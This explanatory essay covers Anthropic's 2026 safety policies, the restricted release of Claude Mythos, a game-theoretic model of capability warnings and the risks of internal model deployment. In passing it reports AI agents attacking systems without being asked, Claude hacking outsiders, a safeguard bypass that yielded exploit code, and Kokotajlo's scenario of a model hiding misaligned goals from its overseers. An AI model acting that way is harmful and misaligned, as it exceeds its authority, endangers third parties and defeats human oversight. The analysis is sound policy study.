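By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the industry also needed to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning stronger ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

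However, he wants companies and governments to slow down together. The only step Anthropic committed to alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This fits the limits of a race to the top, which can spread practices that help a company hire people or win customers. Slowing down is harder to spread this way, because a company that does it alone loses the lead that gives it influence.

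### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Others have followed Anthropic's lead to a fair extent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that some companies built filters much like its own against bioweapon requests, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

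Governments also pressed companies to publish such policies at international summits in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. But it published first and gave the other companies a text to work from.

Customers are a less reliable influence. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell their own models. A less careful product works better for a biologist whose harmless question gets blocked.

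Rivals can also copy a company that lowers its standards. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 policy changes as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic has become one of the leading AI developers. It began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. No company had ever raised so much in an initial public offering.

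It is harder to say how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of Anthropic. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had never trained a model, the best one available at any time would perhaps have been a few months less advanced. But this estimate leaves out Anthropic's effect on its competitors, which may release models sooner and raise more money because they have a strong rival. Ngo suspected that the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch by expecting another safety-minded group to go first, and Anthropic was one of very few such groups.

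Some critics within AI safety think founding Anthropic sped up the race and lost more time than its safety research could ever make up for. They may be right, but OpenAI and Google already had plenty of reason to compete with each other. The best evidence would be internal records showing that rivals moved a launch forward because of Anthropic, but companies don't publish those.

### The promise to pause

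Anthropic's 2023 policy set thresholds of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

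The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is fairly ordinary in a race. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

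On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. The main changes were these:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from theft by hostile states | A commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and lower them if rivals are lax | Start lower, and raise them if rivals do or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
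| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

The main reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also had practical reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished there were stronger models. Governments had acted slowly, and the research institute RAND had described the highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

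Williams and Freund mention another reason, which is that a company that has to pause when a model passes a threshold has an incentive to decide that the model hasn't passed it. This is a real flaw in the old policy, but Anthropic could also have fixed it by letting someone else decide.

Anthropic's main reason for building at the frontier is the second premise of the influence-first argument, adopted as company policy. If every careful developer reasons this way, none pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is sensible, but it works only if companies can check each other's safeguards, and the condition may never be met if they keep those secret.

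People who follow the company disagree about whether it broke its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them think it did. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks Anthropic had always neglected the harm AI does today and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred that Anthropic change its promise openly rather than leave it in place and use a footnote to get out of it.

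The company did keep its promises when they were moderately burdensome. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as its policy required, and it has kept them. It withdrew its much more burdensome promise to pause before having to keep it. By its own account, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so nobody found out whether it would have paused.

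### Who should set the pace?

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but doesn't think this should count for much. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals for slowing down benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise them if they hinder the company. For example, Amodei wants governments to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so only its competitors would have to catch up. Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf would rather see regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

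Karpf's argument is strong because it works even if Amodei is sincere. An executive naturally favours rules he knows his company can follow. But a rule can suit Anthropic and still be good for everyone else, and Amodei also asks for some inconvenient ones. For example, he has since written that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit headed by Dan Hendrycks, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

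More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Nate Soares, Connor Leahy and Andrea Miotti, who all want developers to stop building towards superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

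- **Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement and sells it to investors.** Amodei wrote in September that this "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and that it was starting to happen at Anthropic. If the company also presents it to shareholders as a core advantage, as the organisers say, it will be under pressure to pursue it quickly.
- **Anthropic weakened its safety policy.** It did, although the signers' word "quietly" is unfair. Anthropic announced the new policy in a long post that explained the reasons.
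- **Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.** The record is mixed. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. But it also helped to pass California's SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about what the company should do instead, because the signers, some of whom run AI companies, would give very different answers. The statement also doesn't imply that Anthropic's rivals are safer, since the most careful company in an industry can still be too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) had made much the same point a few weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

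### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei had already answered many of these criticisms in October, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. Four concerned speed: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned its safety policies. The other three were the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

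Amodei said the first four were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and he defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the last three, which he thought Anthropic could have handled better.

He then gave nine examples of his own, all from the past year, of choices that had helped safety and hurt the business. Anthropic supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and refused to sell to companies controlled from China. It also withheld its Mythos models from general release for about four months, which Amodei thinks probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz agrees that these choices hurt the business, but thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

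*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports another sacrifice that Amodei disclosed in the November essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that dates the delay from November to January. Six weeks is half the lead of a company three months ahead. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

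In February Anthropic had stopped promising to wait until its safeguards were good enough, but it was now doing something very like that. This counts in its favour. But the company itself set the standard, judged that it fell short, and will decide when it has done enough. It could also change its mind without breaking a promise.

### Telling motives apart

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer seeks power to make AI safe or talks about safety to gain power. Either kind wants the best models, publishes safety research, and says that worse people would otherwise win. The lists that Calvin and Amodei drew up can't show which kind Anthropic is, because each man chose his own examples.

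A little algebra shows which actions would help. Suppose that a precaution costs a developer C, and that the developer gets back R through its reputation, in the form of better recruits, loyal customers and friendlier regulators. A developer that wants only power takes the precaution if R is greater than C. One that also cares about safety puts a value V on the danger it avoids, and takes the precaution if R + V is greater than C. They behave differently only when

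R < C < R + V.

In an invented example, a delay costs $3 billion and the sincere developer values the added safety at $4 billion. If the reputation is worth $1 billion, only the sincere developer delays. If it is worth $5 billion, both developers delay, and an outsider learns nothing about their motives from the delay. This illustrates an awkward feature of the race to the top. The strategy works by raising R, which makes responsible practices more profitable, and the better it works, the less an outsider can infer from those practices about why a company adopts them.

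This doesn't matter much while R stays above C, because the public gets the precaution either way. It matters more when safety requires a very large sacrifice, such as when a long pause would make a company lose its place in the race. The promise that Anthropic dropped in February was about that situation.

The test also requires outsiders to know that the developer really gave something up. If they can't check, a power-seeking developer can gain the reputation just by claiming to have taken the precaution. A company that was short of chips, for example, could describe the resulting delay as a safety measure. Even when a delay really is for safety, how much the company gave up depends on how far ahead it was. Developers tend to keep that secret, so even a sincere one can't prove how much of its lead it sacrificed.

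Motives can also change. Amodei might have founded Anthropic for the reasons he gives and still find it harder to act on them now that the company has public shareholders. A promise made in advance and checked by an outsider would protect the public against this as well as insincerity.

The delayed training run could become a better test of Anthropic's motives than it is now. Amodei says Anthropic will postpone it further if necessary. If rivals release stronger models in January, and outside evaluators confirm that Anthropic is still waiting only because its security isn't ready, the delay would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that wanted only power would probably have started training.

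## A model withheld as too dangerous: Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei's October 2026 list of sacrifices included Anthropic's decision to hold its Mythos models back from general release. The company announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash or break into a system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

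These abilities came from general progress in coding and reasoning, not from special training in hacking. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that every other leading developer was pursuing the same progress, so criminals and hostile states might soon have similar models. Anthropic decided to let selected defenders use Mythos first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers caught up.

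Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, most of them large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Apple. The others were two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

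Anthropic published a lot about Claude Mythos Preview, even though the public couldn't use it. It released test scores, technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed, and a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card without selling the model. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but Anthropic can later release the document to prove it was written by April. As with GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic combined low openness with high transparency. But it didn't entirely choose the timing, because it had accidentally leaked the model's existence two weeks earlier.

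### What the AI Security Institute measured

Most outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for how capable Mythos was, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023, could check for itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

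Those exercises test one skill at a time. The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

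No one was defending either network, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as often as the first version of Mythos. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already nearly caught up on this test.

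### Time to repair software

The defence of restricting Mythos rests on a long-standing custom in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers privately and waits about 90 days before publishing it, so that they can fix it first. Project Glasswing applied this custom to a tool that finds flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that the project was "really necessary", because defenders had perhaps six months before models that anyone can download caught up at finding bugs.

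Whether the head start was worth much depends on how many flaws people fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself:

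| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers preferred to get unchecked reports straight away. Only 14% of the reported flaws had known fixes. Some of the others had been reported less than 90 days earlier, and Anthropic thought it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Several maintainers also said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

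So the main obstacle was that too few people had time to make repairs. A longer head start helps only if somebody does the work, and many of the people who would have to do it are volunteers. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that fix open-source software, which should help a bit.

Companies also fixed many flaws without Mythos, which was an improvement on a model they could already buy. In three weeks, they used that model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this went faster largely because the companies were repairing their own code.

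### How access widened

Anthropic gave more people access in stages, and the American government had a say in several of them. The sequence below comes from Anthropic's announcements and Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic offers it to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, with strict safeguards; selected defenders get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer |
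| 12 June | A government order leads Anthropic to shut off both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive suggested fixes, but can't give the model instructions directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

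Fable 5 routes most questions about hacking, and many about biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the latest restricted and public models still share the same underlying model. Anthropic now sells that model to everyone but restricts who can use it without the safeguards.

The government's position changed several times. In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By mid-April, officials were negotiating to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*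 cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint". In June, after working with the government on the expansion, Anthropic offered access to twice as many organisations.

On 12 June the government issued a much more drastic order, which barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call the order the most significant American intervention in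 an AI company's operations up to then. OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order took a useful product away from very many people over something that cheaper models could do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but it names the models, so other researchers could repeat the test. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique and promised officials earlier access to future models, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

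Bostrom had expected openness about capabilities to make such interventions easier. Anthropic had said publicly that models like Mythos were dangerous, so officials had good reason to watch them closely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a clear and transparent process set out in law. This order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the concern.

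### Who holds the exploits, and who gets the model

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, said in April that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known piece of software. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. The May figures support this worry, since Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to the maintainers, and more than 4,000 possible ones that nobody had checked. Thieves also had a stronger motive to steal the model's weights.

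Piper's point is a better argument for having someone outside Anthropic oversee what the company does with the flaws it finds than for releasing Mythos to everyone, which would have given criminals the same power. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. But under the October rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company still decides who qualifies for access. It reviews applications for the highest level of access together with the American government, and can withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

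Another objection is that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos from the start, while many of their competitors couldn't. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was similarly vetting users of its own less restricted models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. A firm left out might therefore not know whether a competitor had access.

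The October rules address much of this. They set out the evidence each kind of applicant needs and allow independent researchers to apply for the lowest level, with a decision usually due in two days. A small testing firm can qualify for the middle level if it has existed for a year, has two certified testers and can document its work. These conditions are reasonable, but they came six months after the first partners got the model.

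The remaining complaint is that the warning was, in Altman's words, "fear-based marketing". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher quoted by Stephenson Harwood, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. The British tests make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. But a true warning can still attract customers, and Anthropic planned to charge the partners for Mythos once their free credits ran out. Rivals also learn from such a warning that the company has an impressive model.

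### A warning that rivals can read

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A laboratory with verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which helps defenders protect themselves, or stay silent. A rival then decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up its research. The rival has to infer the laboratory's capability from its choice to speak or stay silent, whereas in the earlier race models each team's capability was simply hidden or revealed.

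The warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't say how advanced the laboratory is. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, though, so a warning suggests that the sender may be ahead. "Advanced" means that the laboratory has reached a milestone that makes it worth chasing and that the rival can still match. An example needs these quantities:

- q = 0.6 is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced.
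- u = 0.5 is how likely the rival must think it is that the sender is advanced before speeding up becomes worthwhile. It already allows for the extra risk of rushing, now that the rival knows about the danger.
- K_H = 2 is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up, and K_L = 1 is what a less advanced one loses.
- C = 5 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, for example to have experts check the evidence and to remove details that would help attackers. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5.
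- b is what a laboratory gains by warning, which includes the safer world it gets to live in and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.
- x is the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning.

A laboratory warns if b is larger than its cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's response. The proportions of laboratories with a dangerous finding that issue a warning are therefore

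advanced: (b − 2x)/5

less advanced: (b − x)/5.

Advanced laboratories warn less often because they have more to lose. This limits how much the rival can learn from a warning. If the rival never sped up, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and it would be missing a good opportunity. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that the remaining warnings would mostly come from laboratories not worth chasing. It therefore speeds up some of the time, just often enough that half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories. At that point it gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Since 60% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced and 40% are not, this requires

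0.6(b − 2x) = 0.4(b − x), which simplifies to x = b/4.

Now suppose that a government or a grateful public raises the reward for warning from 1.5 to 2.

| | b = 1.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 15% | 20% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 22.5% | 30% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 37.5% | 50% |

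If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, the higher reward would lead 25% of advanced laboratories and 32.5% of the others to warn. About 54% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would gain by speeding up more often. As it did, some advanced laboratories would return to silence, until the rival again saw a 50% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory.

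The proportion of dangerous findings that lead a rival to speed up would rise from 6.75% to 12%. An official who looked only at the warnings would still be pleased, because there would be a third more of them, all true and from the same mix of laboratories as before.

### Reporting in confidence

A laboratory could instead report the danger privately to defenders, without alerting the rival. If this were the only way to report and nothing leaked, the rival would keep to its planned pace. Laboratories would also report more often because they would have less to fear. But a private report may reach fewer of the people who need to protect themselves.

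A laboratory may be able to warn privately instead of publicly. Suppose that a public warning is still worth 2 to it, and a private one is worth 1.6 because it protects fewer systems. An advanced laboratory that warns privately gives up 0.4 but avoids an expected loss of 2x. If x were above 20%, every advanced laboratory would warn privately. Only the less advanced would then warn publicly, so the rival would stop chasing. If x were below 20%, all the laboratories would warn publicly, and the rival would want to speed up more. So x settles at 20%, down from 50%.

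Adding the private channel also increases total reporting. The share of advanced laboratories that report their finding rises from 20% to 32%, with a quarter of those reports made privately, and the share of less advanced laboratories that report publicly rises from 30% to 36%. The rival still believes that half of the public warnings come from advanced laboratories.

Confidential reporting would have been harder to arrange for Mythos than the theoretical model implies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon maintain software that much of the world depends on, so Anthropic needed to tell them, but Google also trains some of the strongest rival models. The other defenders employ thousands of people who might talk. Anthropic could keep individual flaws private much more easily than the existence of a model that had found thousands of them. In June it promised to take part in a government clearinghouse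 for software flaws, which is suited to reporting individual flaws privately.

### When a warning makes an accident less likely

A warning lowers the risk of an accident by prompting repairs, but raises it if the rival responds by speeding up. Suppose repairs cut the risk by 3 percentage points and a rival who speeds up adds 6. With only public warnings and a reward of 1.5, each warning lowers the risk by 3 − 0.375 × 6, or 0.75 points on average. At a reward of 2 the effects cancel out, and above that each warning makes an accident more likely.

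Ding shows that this can't happen when a laboratory's only reason for warning is to reduce its own losses from an accident. Such a laboratory must use resources to prepare the warning and expects to lose some of its lead, so it warns only if it thinks the repairs will reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste will increase it. An outside reward removes this assurance, because the laboratory may then warn for the sake of the reward. A small reward can still help, because laboratories don't bear all the harm of an accident and otherwise warn too rarely. If laboratories can also report privately for the same reward, each public warning still lowers the risk on balance, however large the reward is.

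Anthropic's warning in April brought it publicity and, in time, paying customers. Because Anthropic benefited in these ways, its choice to warn doesn't prove that the warning made the world safer, even if its motives were good.

Ding's model leaves out the most direct way competitors learned of Anthropic's progress with Mythos. In the model, a warning contains nothing about general capability, but Anthropic published test scores, so OpenAI could see how capable Mythos was. Ding admits that public records can't show whether this changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had run its own restricted-access programme since February and expanded it soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. Another case Ding cites is better evidence that news of progress can hurry a developer. OpenAI started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours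 that someone else had made a breakthrough.

The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to close, a warning might discourage the rival instead. The belief is exactly 50% only when there is a single rival whose costs everyone knows. With a more varied group of rivals, a higher reward would make them somewhat more convinced that the sender was ahead, but it would still make them speed up more often.

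In Ding's model, every warning is true and verified, so no laboratory can exaggerate a danger to impress customers. No attackers learn from a warning what AI can do, and nobody objects if a company keeps exploits for itself. The model therefore makes confidential reporting look better than it is, since it includes the benefit of keeping a rival calm but not the power that a secret gives its holders. It also leaves out government, so it cannot represent a response like the one in June, when American officials became alarmed about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and users around the world lost access to both within hours.

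## Unreleased models used inside the companies

By March 2026, researchers at Anthropic were using Claude Mythos Preview in their own work. The company announced the model in April and released one of the same class to the public in June. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one.

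Some gap between a company's internal models and its released ones is unavoidable, because the company has to test a model before selling it. But a company might also come to prefer a wide gap, and people outside would have trouble noticing.

### Why a company may keep its best model to itself

A model that is good at AI research can help build a better model, which can then help build the next. This process, called recursive self-improvement, gives a company a reason to want a strong model even if it has no customers for it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that internal use is becoming more valuable and release less attractive.

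Releasing a model takes a lot of work, which slows down the next one. The company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model to do things its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel also expects AI to begin doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. Each release might then anger another group of workers and bring a response from the government, while research kept inside the company would attract much less attention.

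Companies still get most of the money they need from customers. But AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes figures that Patel took from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of its computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, and even by them outsiders account for about two thirds of Claude's use, so Anthropic is still far from being able to do without customers.

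The gap can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. Suppose that the public is always G months behind and that some measure of capability doubles every D months. The best internal model is then ahead by a factor of

2^(G/D).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A six-month gap between models therefore meant a 1.8-fold difference in task length at the old pace and means a 2.8-fold difference now. If the doubling time fell to two months, the difference would be eightfold.

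### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

In 2025, a year after he resigned from OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train AGI before the end of the decade. He guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected company leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. He also expected AGI to make the secret easier to keep, since the research would need fewer people.

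A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system could be trusted. Another small group, of company leaders and government officials, would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo lists some decisions they might face. Should the system always be honest, or lie when lying seems to serve the greater good? Whom should it obey if the government and the company's leaders disagree? Should the company redesign it so that people can monitor its thoughts, if that takes a lot of time and money and makes it less capable? The security team might also want to use it to find out which employees are leaking.

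Kokotajlo's argument about safety depends on the possibility that an AI system will have the wrong goals and try to stop people noticing. Engineers can usually find and fix a fault that the system does nothing to hide, but he thought that one hidden fault of this kind could be catastrophic once AI was more capable than its overseers and had wide access to their computers. He expected hurried development to produce at least a few. The people in charge would also have a reason to miss them, because they wouldn't want to believe they had been taking huge risks.

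Kokotajlo reasons that even company leaders who wanted power for themselves would tell the president about a secret project. If the president knew nothing about it and an employee exposed it, he might shut it down. If the company had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that it needed help keeping it from China, he would probably see the same employee as a traitor, and the White House could help discredit the whistleblower. The White House would have little ability to check the company's claims, since any outside expert it consulted might leak.

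Kokotajlo had previously thought that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power. By 2025 he thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever they knew, and that the Chinese government would find out by spying, as Stalin did about the Manhattan Project. He had also thought of openness as a single scale from total secrecy to published weights, but now thought a company could tell people what its systems could do, and let scientists study them, while keeping the weights from terrorists. He had once hoped to prevent a seizure of power by making sure good people got to AGI first, but now expected that even good people would be tempted to abuse it, which directly contradicts the fourth premise of the influence-first argument.

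The case for disclosure depends heavily on the claim that rivals are already going at nearly full speed. If they are, disclosure can't make them much more reckless. But Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks suggests that at least one company is still showing some caution, which it could abandon. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident in his conclusions and was even less sure of his recommendations.

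Kokotajlo wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be wrong and to promise not to do it. Once its models reached an agreed score, a company would publish its best internal results on all the capabilities that matter. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, its argument that it isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise that argument without asking permission. He thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the company's reasoning.

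Some commenters objected that disclosure might tell rivals a lot, since American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal results would show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money, and rivals could train their own models on the answers that outside researchers got. Another commenter replied that a rule binding every company should be judged by its overall effect, and that shrinking the leader's lead does harm only if the leader would have used the larger lead for safety work. He also thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

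### Would publicity spread the power?

The strongest reply to Kokotajlo also came from a commenter, who accepted his fears about power but denied that publicity would help. If a superintelligent AI does what its makers intend, the people who choose its goals hold all the power, no matter how many others are watching. Developers may promise to make the AI loyal to humanity rather than to themselves, but this is much the same as making it loyal to themselves and being nice, since everyone depends on their goodwill either way.

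The commenter then considers what would happen if the developers told someone. If they told the president, he would gain the power. If they announced everything and tried to let the public choose the AI's goals, the government would either take over the process or leave it to something as unreliable as an ordinary election. No existing method for combining the wishes of billions of people could be trusted with a decision this large.

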